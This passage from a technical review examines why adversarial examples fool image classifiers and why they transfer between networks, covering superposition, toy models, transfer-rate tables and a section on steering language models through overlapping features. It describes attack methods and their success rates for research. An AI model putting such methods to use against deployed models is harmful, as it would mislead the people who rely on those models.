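Changing the labels can prevent the averaging. Li, Pan and colleagues proved that if training uses a separate label for each cluster, every neuron aligns with one cluster's centre, and the resulting two-class classifier is about as robust as possible. They also merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five and trained ResNet18 networks on either the two group labels or the original ten. The network trained on ten labels predicted the group more accurately under ℓ2 PGD attacks. But training on ten labels isn't enough to make a network robust, since Allen-Zhu and Li's ordinary ResNet-34 was also trained on ten and still scored 0% under attack. Averaging might continue within each class, or the remaining fragility might have another cause.

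Changing the activation function can also make a network more robust. In *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, Min and Vidal (2025) replaced the ReLU with a polynomial version that also multiplies a neuron's response by a power of the cosine between its weights and the input. This weakens the response of a neuron whose weights point along the average of several cluster centres. For example, the average direction of 12 perpendicular centres has a cosine of only 0.29 with each of them, and the cubic version multiplies the response by the square of that, 0.083. Min and Vidal proved that, for clusters with little internal variation, gradient flow on such a network finds a nearly optimally robust classifier without training on adversarial examples.

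In a test with 20 clusters in 2,000 dimensions, the polynomial network was nearly as robust as possible, unlike an ordinary two-layer ReLU network, a four-layer network, a network with a different standard nonlinearity and a linear classifier. All five learned from the same distribution, so the data alone can't explain the difference in robustness. This is the clearest evidence against the view that the data makes every accurate model fragile, though the data in this test had no near-duplicate atoms.

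Even when gradient descent converges to a robust solution, it may do so very slowly. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, studied a ReLU network with two neurons and two training points, at −1 and 1. The most robust boundary is at 0, and for almost all initial weights the learned boundary's distance from it shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the number of steps. At that rate, halving the distance reached after 1,000 steps takes a million steps. Starting with small weights, however, can make the distance negligible early on.

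It is uncertain how far these theories apply to deep networks, because real attacks vary more than a single shared direction would allow. In the numerical example, gradients for different inputs nearly coincide, so a perturbation shared by a whole class is almost as efficient as one made for a single input. Deep networks don't fit this pattern. Mądry and colleagues found nearly perpendicular attacks on a single image, and universal perturbations must be much longer than image-specific ones. Shifts along the difference between class averages transfer only when they are large. Dense mixtures and class averages may therefore explain a weak component that networks share, with most of the damage from an image-specific attack coming from other directions.

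## Interference between features inside a network

Dense mixtures can form even in a network with enough neurons to give every feature its own. Real networks may not have that many. An image classifier may need to distinguish thousands of textures, parts and objects in a layer with only a few hundred dimensions, in which case the directions that represent them can't all be perpendicular. Several researchers think attacks exploit the overlap between these directions.

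### More features than dimensions

A network represents features in superposition if it stores more of them in a layer than the layer has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, used the idea to explain why a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. They describe a layer's activations, the numbers that its neurons output, as a weighted sum:

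h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … = Wf

Here fᵢ measures how strongly feature i is present in the input, and wᵢ is the direction that represents it. This is sparse coding, where W is an overcomplete dictionary and f is a sparse code because any one input contains only a few of the features.

Superposition works because features rarely occur together. A layer with one dimension can store two features that are never negative by setting h = f₁ − f₂ and reading them back as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). Both readings are correct unless both features are present. If each is independently present in 1% of inputs, that happens once in 10,000 inputs. Without the ReLU, each reading is wrong whenever the other feature is present. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) show that as two features stored in one dimension become sparser, a ReLU decoder recovers nearly all the variance of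 both, but every linear decoder misses at least half.

In a layer with more dimensions, the network can read feature j by taking the inner product of h with wⱼ. If all the directions have length 1, the result is

wⱼ·h = fⱼ + Σ fᵢ(wᵢ·wⱼ)

where the sum runs over every feature except j. That sum is the interference. It is usually small because few features are active at once, and a negative bias before a ReLU can suppress it. An attacker can instead activate many features slightly, choosing the sign of each change so that all of them push the reading of feature j the same way. Elhage and colleagues reported evidence of a link between superposition and adversarial examples in small models.

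With a fixed ℓ2 budget, interference in one layer can increase an attack's effect only by a limited factor. If d directions of length 1 are spread evenly over m dimensions, the squared inner products of any one direction with all d of them add up to d/m. An attacker who can change the features by a total length of ε can therefore shift one reading by up to ε√(d/m) before the ReLU, compared with ε if the directions were perpendicular. For 100 features in 20 dimensions, the maximum shift is 2.2 times as large as it would be with perpendicular directions.

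### Activations instead of pixels

Weitzner and Giryes's dictionary describes pixels, so it is the same for every network that classifies the same images. Training determines W, which describes the activations of a single network. Two networks could represent the same features but have different pairs of features overlap. Interference can therefore make a network vulnerable to attacks that don't transfer, and a theory of transfer also has to explain why separate networks would end up with the same overlaps.

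Exact sparse coding and models of superposition are also vulnerable to perturbations in different directions. Exact sparse coding divides a perturbation by the dictionary's singular values, so the dangerous directions are those with small singular values. In models of superposition, the perturbation changes the features f, which the network then multiplies by W, so the dangerous directions are those with large singular values, as in compressible networks. Evidence that superposition makes networks fragile therefore does not show that a dictionary's small singular values make them fragile. The two weaknesses would coincide only if later layers separated near-duplicate features about as precisely as an exact sparse coder does.

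### Superposition and vulnerability in toy models

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) extended Elhage and colleagues' experiments. They trained 30 small networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). The sparsity of the data varied across the networks, from every feature being present in every input to each feature being present in a tenth of the inputs.

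Superposition is easy to measure here because the true features are known. A feature's direction has length about 1 if the network represents the feature and close to 0 if it ignores it, so the sum of the squared lengths divided by 20 gives the number of features per dimension. The attack adds a little noise to the input and then takes one gradient step to raise the reconstruction error, with the perturbation's ℓ2 norm limited to 10% of the average input's length.

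Sparser data led to more features per dimension and to greater vulnerability. Elhage and colleagues designed an attack that targets one output feature at a time, and with it the correlation between superposition and vulnerability was about 0.99. With the gradient attack, vulnerability dipped where the networks stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions, as in the one-dimensional example. One likely reason is that each feature then overlaps with only one other, so an attacker has few overlaps to combine.

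Varying the sparsity changes the data as well as the network, so a correlation across these networks doesn't isolate the effect of superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that the change in data should hide this effect, not create it, because sparser inputs leave more ReLUs at zero, which blocks more of the attack. They also changed the networks while keeping the data fixed, by training on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs. At a given sparsity, this adversarial training lowered both vulnerability and the number of features per dimension. In one comparison, the average interference between features was about twice as high in the ordinary network as in the robust one.

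However, adversarial training often made a network more robust than expected from its remaining superposition. Gorton and Lewis suspect that robustness depends on which features overlap as well as how many there are. Adversarial training could also make a network robust in some other way and reduce superposition as a by-product.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* found the same drop in superposition and traced it to features that the network stops representing. To identify those features, it used data with 30 randomly chosen features scaled up by a factor of 6 and the other 70 scaled down to a fifth of their size. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at each of four sparsity levels, while ordinary training dropped none at the two sparsest levels.

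The scaling makes this result almost inevitable. An active weak feature had a value of about 0.2, and the attack budget was around 1 or more, so an attack could swamp any weak feature. Ignoring a weak feature added only about 0.04 to the squared error when it was active. The experiment confirms that adversarial training removes features that aren't worth defending, but size determined which features those were, so the experiment doesn't show that overlap made them vulnerable.

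### ResNet18 and a corrected chart

Nobody knows the true features of a trained image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis used an indirect measure. They took ResNet18 networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet against ℓ2 attacks of different sizes, including one trained without attacks. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the activations at several depths, allowing each autoencoder 8, 16 or 32 active features. At a given number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. (The layer widths that Gorton and Lewis list, 256 to 2,048, are those of the larger ResNet50, so the description contains a mistake somewhere.)

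They take better reconstruction as a sign of less superposition, because an autoencoder with a fixed number of features does worse when the network has more features to capture. Their only check on other causes was to standardise the activations, which removes differences in scale. Shi and colleagues point out that this leaves confounding factors untested. For example, if a layer with 512 dimensions went from 400 perpendicular features to 200, its activations would become easier to reconstruct, although it had no superposition before or after. Comparing the networks with principal component analysis could detect this, since if a network used fewer dimensions, any method would find its activations easier to reconstruct.

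Gorton and Lewis also counted how many autoencoder features were active for 100,000 images. If attacks exploit interference, they should activate many features that the clean image doesn't.

| Average number of active features | Clean images | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
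| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

A correction on 15 September 2025 fixed an error in the plotting code that had exaggerated the difference between clean and attacked images. In the corrected results, PGD images still activate 2.8 times as many features as clean images in the last stage. FGSM images activate only 2% more features than clean images in that stage and 3% more in the stage before.

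These counts resemble the excess atoms in Weitzner and Giryes's synthetic test, but Gorton and Lewis, unlike Weitzner and Giryes, didn't compare the attacks with noise of equal norm. The comparison matters because an autoencoder trained on clean activations may activate extra features for any unfamiliar input. FGSM also adds almost no extra features in the last stage. If it still fooled the network on most images, an error can't require many extra features there, but Gorton and Lewis don't report how often either attack succeeded. They acknowledge that they couldn't change superposition directly in a real network, and so couldn't measure how much of the network's vulnerability it causes.

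### Attacks on a known geometry

Stevinson and colleagues designed a classification task in which they could calculate the best attack in advance. The inputs form k groups, one per class, and the correct label is the group with the largest sum. Most inputs are zero, and the rest lie between 0 and 1. The network maps the inputs linearly to m dimensions, with m smaller than k, and then linearly to k class scores. Inputs of the same class end up with the same direction, so the m-dimensional layer holds k class directions in superposition.

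In this task, unlike with photographs, one can recompute the correct label after any perturbation by adding up the groups again. Stevinson and colleagues count an attack as adversarial only if it changes the network's label without changing the correct label.

In the trained networks, the second map turned out to be the transpose of the first. The score of class j is then vⱼ·h, where vⱼ is that class's direction. Proposition 1 gives the perturbation of a fixed ℓ2 length that does most to move an input from class j to class k:

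δ ∝ Wᵀ(v_k − vⱼ)

Each input changes in proportion to the inner product of its direction with v_k − vⱼ. Inputs that belong to neither class also change, unless their direction has equal inner products with v_k and vⱼ.

### Five classes in a plane

Suppose there are five classes, each with one input, and two dimensions to hold them. The network spaces the class directions evenly, 72 degrees apart, in the order 1 to 5. To move an input from class 1 to class 2, the best attack changes the five inputs in proportion to

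(−0.69, 0.69, 1.12, 0, −1.12)

If the network had five dimensions and perpendicular directions, the best attack would be proportional to (−1, 1, 0, 0, 0), which lowers the evidence for class 1, raises it for class 2, and changes nothing else.

The strange values come from the angles between the vectors. The vector v₂ − v₁ points 126 degrees round from v₁. It is only 18 degrees from the direction for class 3, but 54 degrees from the direction for class 2. Raising input 3 therefore favours class 2 over class 1 more than raising input 2 does. The direction for class 5 is almost opposite to v₂ − v₁, so the attack lowers input 5. The direction for class 4 overlaps equally with those for classes 1 and 2, so changing input 4 would not affect the choice between them.

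Take the input (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). The network gives class 1 a score of 1 and class 2 a score of 0.31, so the attack has to close a gap of 0.69. It does so at a length of 0.37, when the input is

(0.86, 0.14, 0.22, 0, −0.22)

Any longer attack in this direction makes the network choose class 2, although input 1 is still almost four times as large as any other. With perpendicular directions, the attack needs a length of 0.71, and by then the input is (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0). The correct answer is about to change too, so the attack isn't adversarial. (If inputs can't be negative, the attack on the two-dimensional network has to leave input 5 alone and needs a length of 0.47, still well short of 0.71.)

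The perturbation would seem arbitrary to someone who looked only at the inputs, because it changes the evidence for classes 3 and 5 more than the evidence for the two classes in question. Gorton and Lewis suggest that perturbations of photographs look like noise for the same reason, since an attack may work mainly through features unrelated to either label.

### What the alignment with theory establishes

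Stevinson and colleagues compared the formula's perturbations with those that PGD found on networks of three sizes. They trained five networks of each size and ran 1,000 attacks on each. The average cosine similarity between the formula's perturbations and PGD's was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. For random perturbations of the same length, it was 0.

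The agreement between PGD and the formula is limited evidence of interference, because they would agree even if all the class directions were perpendicular. The network is linear, so Wᵀ(v_k − vⱼ) is the gradient of the difference between two class scores, and PGD follows gradients. Shi and colleagues also caution that the attack formula doesn't by itself establish superposition as the cause.

An independent team repeated the experiments in 2026 and confirmed this. When the team let PGD continue after the label first changed, the attacks had a cosine similarity to the formula of 1.00 for all three sizes. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, attacks still matched the formula but failed to cross the boundary. As a fairer baseline, the team also tested random perturbations that happened to succeed, whose average similarity to the formula was 0.64, 0.43 and 0.21 for the three sizes.

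Better evidence comes from varying how tightly the network has to pack its classes. The table shows accuracy under attack for layers with two and five dimensions, in the original work and the replication.

| Classes per dimension | Original, 2 dims | Replication, 2 dims | Original, 5 dims | Replication, 5 dims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 100% | 92.0% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 75.8% | 79.5% | 87.2% | 70.5% |
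| 3 | 31.0% | 50.4% | 59.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 18.7% | 33.5% | 30.1% |

Accuracy falls steadily in every column. Some values differ because the replication trained its networks four times as long and used a stronger attack. This attack uses random starting points, which the paper describes but the released code omits.

Within each column, the number of classes rises along with superposition, and more classes give an attacker more wrong labels to aim for. Comparing the columns suggests that this isn't the main cause of the fragility. In the replication, ten classes in five dimensions left accuracy at 70.5%, while eight classes in two dimensions left it at 18.7%. Tight packing is therefore enough to make a network fragile in this task.

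### Why separate networks might share their interference

Proposition 2 gives a condition under which attacks transfer. If one network's directions are a rotation or reflection of another's, the inner products between directions within each network are the same, so both networks have the same best attacks, even if none of their activations match.

They can also share none. Suppose a second network spaces the same five classes evenly around the circle but in the order 1, 3, 5, 2, 4. Its best attack from class 1 to class 2 is proportional to (−1.81, 1.81, −1.12, 0, 1.12), which changes inputs 3 and 5 in the opposite direction from the first network's attack. The first network's attack has no effect on the second network's activations, because the contributions of the five input changes cancel exactly. The two networks are equally tightly packed and classify clean inputs equally well. There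 are 12 ways to arrange five classes around a circle, not counting rotations and reflections, and no arrangement is favoured when the inputs are independent.

Stevinson and colleagues tested whether correlations in the data could settle the arrangement. They used three kinds of data. In the first, inputs were independent. In the second, each class had a partner whose inputs tended to be active at the same time. In the third, the classes formed a ring, and neighbours on the ring were often active together while distant classes rarely were. The preprint version of the paper, *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, gives these results for seven classes in two dimensions:

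| Correlations in the data | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|
| None | 18% |
| Between paired classes | 32% |
| Around a ring of classes | 94% |

The networks differed only in their random initial weights, so the correlations must account for the increase. Stevinson and colleagues also measured how similar the arrangements were by correlating the inner products in one network with those in another. The similarity rose from 0.23 without correlations to 0.47 with pairs and 0.88 with a ring.

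The replication showed the same trends, but its results call the explanation into question. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that networks separate features that are often active together, because those would interfere most. But when the replication paired six classes in a two-dimensional layer, the classes in each pair moved towards each other, until the six classes occupied only about three directions. With enough dimensions, paired classes stayed roughly perpendicular. Correlated data may therefore give networks the same arrangement by merging features as well as by separating them.

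In this account, as in Weitzner and Giryes's, separate networks share a weakness because of the data, but the relevant property of the data is different. Weitzner and Giryes point to how similar atoms are as patterns of pixels, and Stevinson and colleagues to how often features occur together. Two nearly identical edges might rarely appear in the same place, while a beak and a feather often appear together despite looking nothing alike. One could test the two accounts against each other by changing how often features occur together without changing the features themselves.

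### Image classifiers with a bottleneck

To test the idea on photographs, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10, then froze each network and replaced its last layer with a bottleneck. The bottleneck consists of one linear map to a small number of dimensions and a second from those dimensions to the ten class scores. Ten dimensions are enough to give each class its own direction, while a narrower bottleneck forces the class directions to overlap.

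The preprint gives these results for ℓ∞ attacks:

| Dimensions in the bottleneck | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 54% | 67% | 76% | 81% |
| Correct labels that survive a budget of 0.01 | 61.7% | 69.6% | 77.0% | 81.8% |
| Correct labels that survive a budget of 0.05 | 4.9% | 6.7% | 9.3% | 10.5% |
| Attacks that transfer at a budget of 0.05 | 38.8% | 32.1% | 25.9% | 25.4% |

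A tighter bottleneck makes the network more fragile and helps attacks transfer, as the theory predicts. But even without a tight bottleneck, attacks at the larger budget overturn nearly 90% of the correct labels, and about two-thirds of the transfer remains. Packing the classes together explains only the difference between the columns. The rest of the fragility and transfer must come from earlier layers, superposition of other features or something else.

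Narrow margins may also explain the difference between the columns. A two-dimensional bottleneck reduces the network's clean accuracy by a third, so many of the inputs it still labels correctly are probably so close to a decision boundary that a small push in almost any direction could change their labels. Measuring how many labels stay the same under random noise at each width would show how much of the fragility is due to narrow margins.

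The shared arrangement also depends on the network making mistakes. Transformers trained only on CIFAR-10 consistently placed classes such as cat and dog close together across random starts. A transformer first trained on more than 14 million other images reached nearly 100% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and its classes were spaced about equally, in an order that varied from one start to the next. The preprint concludes that the arrangement reflects which classes a network confuses. If so, transfer through the bottleneck should decrease as classifiers become more accurate.

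These experiments control only ten known classes in one added layer. In an ordinary network, thousands of unknown features may overlap in every layer, and an attacker can change them only by changing pixels. In the toy models, the inputs are the features themselves, so an attacker can raise 50 unrelated features by a tiny amount each. Whether a small change to a photograph can do the same depends on how the earlier layers compute the features.

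### A fragile network without superposition

The preprint also describes a network that is fragile even though its features are perpendicular. The network learns to add two whole numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, with 100% accuracy. It represents each number by sines and cosines at about seven frequencies, stored along perpendicular directions, and combines them with the trigonometric formulas for the sum of two angles.

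Each number is input as a list of 113 entries, with a 1 in that number's position and zeros elsewhere. An attack changes these entries slightly, which corrupts the sines and cosines. PGD needed a perturbation of length 0.17 to make the network get 0 + 0 wrong. A perturbation built directly from the network's frequencies, without gradients, needed a length of 0.22. Changing a single entry required a length of 0.97, and random noise required 2.04.

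None of the attacks transferred to networks that had learned different frequencies. These networks all solved the same task perfectly but were vulnerable to different attacks. Training on the same data therefore doesn't guarantee shared weaknesses when the data allows several equally good solutions. However, lists of zeros with a single 1 have none of the structure of photographs, and that structure might lead image classifiers to more similar solutions.

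Robust training that guarantees correct labels within a small perturbation budget raised accuracy from 0% to 85% under an ℓ∞ attack of size 0.005, but larger attacks still succeeded through the same frequencies. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. Dense mixtures, which form on perpendicular features, support the same conclusion.

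### Interference shared between language models

The toy experiments don't show whether separately trained networks of realistic size share their interference. In *Signal in the Noise* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026), Gong, Lai and colleagues looked for shared interference in two small language models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small, using sparse autoencoders with 32,768 features. They measured the interference between two features by the cosine similarity of their directions, and used a separate text-embedding model to find pairs with unrelated meanings.

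When Gong and colleagues pushed a model's activations along one feature's direction, its next-word predictions shifted towards the meaning of a second, overlapping feature. The shift was larger when the two features interfered more, even after controlling for their similarity in meaning. Overlapping directions therefore affect what a trained model outputs, at least when its activations are changed directly.

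They then collected pairs of features that interfered in both small models and tested them on larger ones. They put short pieces of text that activate one feature in front of a prompt and counted how often words related to the other feature appeared among the model's 30 most likely next words. For places, numbers and scientific terms, they compared text from strongly interfering features with text from random features in Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (9 billion). Related words appeared more often with the interfering text in all nine cases, by 0.3 to 6.0 percentage points. In Llama 70B, for example, place names appeared 28.2% of the time with interfering text and 24.5% with random text.

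The effect is small and uneven. For number features, text from weakly interfering features did better than text from strongly interfering ones in two of the three large models. Several other kinds of feature showed no clear carry-over.

Some of the carry-over may come from real associations instead of accidental overlap. Gong and colleagues asked two language models to look for a hidden link in 459,229 shared pairs, and at least one model found a plausible link in only 27.7% of them. But when one of those models had to choose which was more closely related, a strongly interfering pair or a weakly interfering pair equally close in meaning, it chose the strongly interfering pair 64.3% of the time. The features in the strongly interfering pairs may tend to occur in the same texts. If so, the networks would share the overlap for the reason Stevinson and colleagues suggest.

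These interventions aren't adversarial perturbations in the usual sense. The added text is easy to see, its size isn't limited, and it succeeds by changing which words the model is likely to produce rather than by causing an error. A closer test for image classifiers would identify which pairs of features interfere in separately trained networks, then check whether attacks transfer more often between networks that share more of these pairs.

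## Why an attack on one model fools another

Measured transfer rates range from almost 0% to almost 100%, depending on the attack, the allowed perturbation size and the two networks. A weakness in the images alone can't explain this range, because then a perturbation that fools one network should usually fool others trained on the same images.

### Transfer rates by architecture

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reviews over a hundred attacks and tests them under the same settings. Its usual source model is ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and its ℓ∞ budget is 16/255, twice that of Weitzner and Giryes. The table shows the success rates of some of these attacks on 1,000 images. VGG-16 and Inception-v3 are also convolutional networks, while ViT and Swin are vision transformers.

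| Attack computed on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 itself | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, untargeted | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| I-FGSM, untargeted | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 15.7% |
| MI-FGSM, untargeted | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| OPS, untargeted | 99.8% | 98.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% | 96.3% |
| Logit, targeted | 57.2% | 22.8% | 19.4% | 2.4% | 10.5% |
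| OPS, targeted | 84.4% | 19.7% | 27.3% | 13.0% | 24.8% |
| L2T, targeted | 100.0% | 80.5% | 79.4% | 41.5% | 84.3% |

I-FGSM repeats FGSM in ten small steps, much like PGD. MI-FGSM adds momentum, so each step also follows earlier gradients. OPS combines gradients from many transformed and randomly perturbed copies of the image, and L2T searches for the best combination of transformations at each step. The logit attack raises the chosen class's score.

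The target's architecture matters most for the simple attacks. I-FGSM fooled VGG-16 almost five times as often as ViT, but OPS fooled both on more than 90% of images with the same source and budget. ResNet-50 and ViT therefore share many weaknesses. I-FGSM rarely finds them because ResNet-50's gradient at one exact image leads mostly to weaknesses that only ResNet-50 has. Transforming the image changes the details of that gradient and leaves the weaknesses that persist across versions of the image. Attacking several networks at once has a similar effect. MI-FGSM fooled ViT on 14.5% of images when its source was ResNet-50, and on 32.2% when it used four convolutional networks together.

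These rates overstate transfer somewhat, because the success formula counts every wrong label, including those the target would have given without an attack. On an adversarially trained network, I-FGSM had a success rate of 39.7%. MEF, one of the strongest attacks on ordinary networks, reached only 47.6%, so most of the 39.7% is probably errors the network would have made anyway.

An untargeted attack transfers if the second network also misclassifies the image, even if one network labels a perturbed bus a "tram" and the other a "greenhouse". A targeted attack transfers only if the second network also predicts the target class. This is much harder. OPS fooled Swin on 96.3% of images without a target class and on 24.8% with one. Targeted transfer is also better evidence for a theory of shared directions, because the same direction has to lead to the same class in both networks. L2T's 84.3%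 on Swin shows that this can happen between a convolutional network and a transformer, at least with this budget.

### Smaller budgets

A perturbation of 16/255 can also fool a network by obscuring part of the picture. To reduce this effect, Wang, Zheng and colleagues also tested a budget of 4/255 in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026). They used only images that every network in the comparison had labelled correctly before the attack. The table gives average success rates on three other networks (ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B and Swin-B) for attacks computed on an ordinary ResNet-50.

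| Attack | Untargeted, 16/255 | Untargeted, 4/255 | Targeted, 16/255 | Targeted, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 6.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MEF | 49.4% | 8.6% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| OPS | 71.9% | 14.3% | 11.7% | 0.3% |

PGD fooled ResNet-50, the network it was designed against, on at least 99% of images in all four settings. With the smaller budget, it fooled another network only about once in 36 attempts.

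The results for plain PGD matter most to the sparse-coding explanation, because Weitzner and Giryes's evidence comes from plain PGD perturbations. If those perturbations worked mainly through weak directions that all networks share, they should transfer without momentum or image transformations.

### Adversarially trained source models

One of the best predictors of transfer is how the source model was trained. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, computed targeted attacks on several versions of ResNet-50. Each version had undergone adversarial training against ℓ2 perturbations of a different size. The attacks took 300 steps within an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. With an attack that raises the chosen class's score, the success rates were:

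| ℓ2 budget in the source's training | VGG16 | DenseNet121 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 40.0% | 77.9% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 78.8% | 84.0% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| 1 | 62.4% | 67.0% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

Attacks transferred much better when the source network had been trained against tiny perturbations, even when the target was a transformer. Making the source still more robust made the attacks less effective on the convolutional networks. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon suggest that a very robust network ignores many features that ordinary networks rely on, so an attack on it doesn't alter those features.

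They also compared the networks' internal features. They altered one image until the source's second-to-last layer responded to it as it did to an unrelated image, then checked whether other networks also responded similarly to the two images. In VGG16, the average cosine similarity was 0.33 with an ordinary source, 0.53 with a source trained at 0.1 and 0.33 with one trained at 5. In ViT, it was 0.07, 0.20 and 0.09. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon conclude that ordinary networks may share few features, and that attacks transfer between them through this small overlap. The absolute similarities are hard to judge without a baseline for unaltered images, but a fixed baseline can't explain why they rise and then fall.

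Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, confirmed the benefit of robust sources on more architectures. They built ordinary and adversarially trained versions of 36 networks, then picked four small architectures as sources and eight larger ones as targets. Their attack, MIG, uses momentum and averages gradients along a path from a black image to the picture. With a budget of 16/255, the targets' average accuracy was:

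| Source model | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Lower accuracy means more transfer. The fair comparison is down each column, because adversarially trained networks also tend to make more mistakes on clean images. Attacks made on adversarially trained networks lowered accuracy more for both kinds of target, and the difference was largest when the target was also adversarially trained. The advantage held for attacks from convolutional networks to transformers and from transformers to convolutional networks.

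### Aligned and unaligned gradients

Wang, Zheng and colleagues looked for an explanation in the networks' gradients. For each image and network, they made a map with +1 where raising a pixel value raises the loss, −1 where it lowers the loss, and 0 where the effect is negligible. They then averaged the cosine similarity of two networks' maps over 100 images.

The similarity was near zero among four ordinary classifiers, and also between ordinary and adversarially trained ones. It was consistently positive among four adversarially trained classifiers with different architectures. Responding to the same part of the picture can't by itself explain the positive similarity, because two maps that cover the same pixels with unrelated signs would still have a similarity near zero.

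Transfer followed the same pattern, although the raw rates were low. With a budget of 4/255, PGD transferred between adversarially trained classifiers on an average of 5.8% of images, but even direct attacks on these networks succeeded only 14.2% to 42.0% of the time. Transferred attacks succeeded about 18% as often as direct attacks on the same target. For the ordinary networks, the figure is around 3%, assuming that direct attacks nearly always succeed on them, as they did on ResNet-50.

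Attacks rarely transferred between models that were trained differently, even when the models shared an architecture. PGD perturbations made on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 0.4% of images, and perturbations made on the adversarially trained model fooled the ordinary one on 5.6%. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found a similar pattern when they swapped the visual encoder in a model that answers questions about pictures. Between robust encoders, 6.0% to 11.8% of attacks transferred, but at most 0.6% transferred from the ordinary CLIP encoder to a robust one.

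An attack can transfer between two networks with almost unrelated gradients if the perturbation budget is large. Suppose a network changes its label when every pixel value moves by 0.5/255 in the worst direction, and a second network's gradient signs agree with the first's on 52% of pixel values, which gives a cosine similarity of 0.04. If the loss is roughly linear and all pixel values matter equally, a perturbation along the second network's signs has 4% of the worst-case effect on the first. At 16/255, that equals a worst-case perturbation of 0.64/255, which is enough to change the label. At 4/255, it equals only 0.16/255, which isn't enough. This would help to explain why transfer drops so steeply at small budgets.

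The gradients of ordinary networks are not aligned, which is a problem for Allen-Zhu and Li's theory of dense mixtures. Two networks like the one in the earlier numerical example would have nearly the same gradients. If real networks contain dense mixtures, other sensitivities must outweigh them.

The sparse-coding explanation is also hard to reconcile with the alignment among robust networks. Adversarial training made the networks' gradients more aligned, and the maps of robust networks concentrated on meaningful parts of the image. If networks share attacks because they all respond to the dictionary's weak directions, adversarial training should have reduced that response and left them with less in common. Weitzner and Giryes could reply that adversarial training removes some of the shared sensitivity but even more of the sensitivity specific to each network. The alignment measurements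 don't rule this out, because they measure the proportion of sensitivity that networks share, not the amount.

### Backbone, pretraining and training images

*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, 2026) examines which similarities between two networks predict transfer. The researchers built 60 detectors of manipulated faces, one for each combination of six architectures, two kinds of pretraining (on ImageNet or on face recognition) and five sets of training images. They perturbed 2,000 manipulated images with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 to make each detector accept them as authentic. They then tested the perturbed images on the other 59 detectors, counting only images that the target had classified correctly before the attack.

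The table shows how many percentage points the success rate rose when source and target shared a property and the other relevant properties stayed fixed. AutoAttack is adapted here to two classes. CW-EOT searches for a perturbation that still works after small random rotations, shifts, changes of scale and added noise.

| Property shared by source and target | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact backbone | 22.3 | 13.5 |
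| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training images | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Architecture family | 3.7 | 7.1 |

These effects are large compared with the average success rates, which were 7.2% for AutoAttack and 19.5% for CW-EOT. AutoAttack transferred mainly between detectors with the same backbone, while CW-EOT depended more on the detectors' training data. Mamede and colleagues suggest that networks with the same backbone have similar sensitivities to their input, while networks with the same training data learn similar features. They trained each combination only once, so some of the variation may come from random initial weights.

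Sharing training images probably has an effect because detectors trained on the same kind of manipulation, such as swapping a face or synthesising a whole one, learned to detect the same traces of it. The training sets differ mainly in the kind of manipulation, and a dictionary of edges and textures would be much the same for all of them. The effect therefore supports an explanation based on the data less than it first seems to.

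A target can be vulnerable even when average transfer is low. Mamede and colleagues also counted an attack on an image as successful if a perturbation from any eligible source, made with either attack method, fooled the target. They excluded sources that shared the target's backbone or had been trained on all of its manipulated training images. By this measure, the average success rate was 64.5%. A real attacker wouldn't know which perturbation to choose, and trying many succeeds more often than trying one, but most images had at least one working perturbation from a rather different detector.

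### One dictionary, many networks

The sparse-coding dictionary of a set of photographs is the same for every network trained on them, so it can't explain why attacks transfer between some pairs of networks and not others. It could explain only a minimum level of transfer common to every pair, and that minimum appears to be low for plain PGD attacks between ordinary networks.

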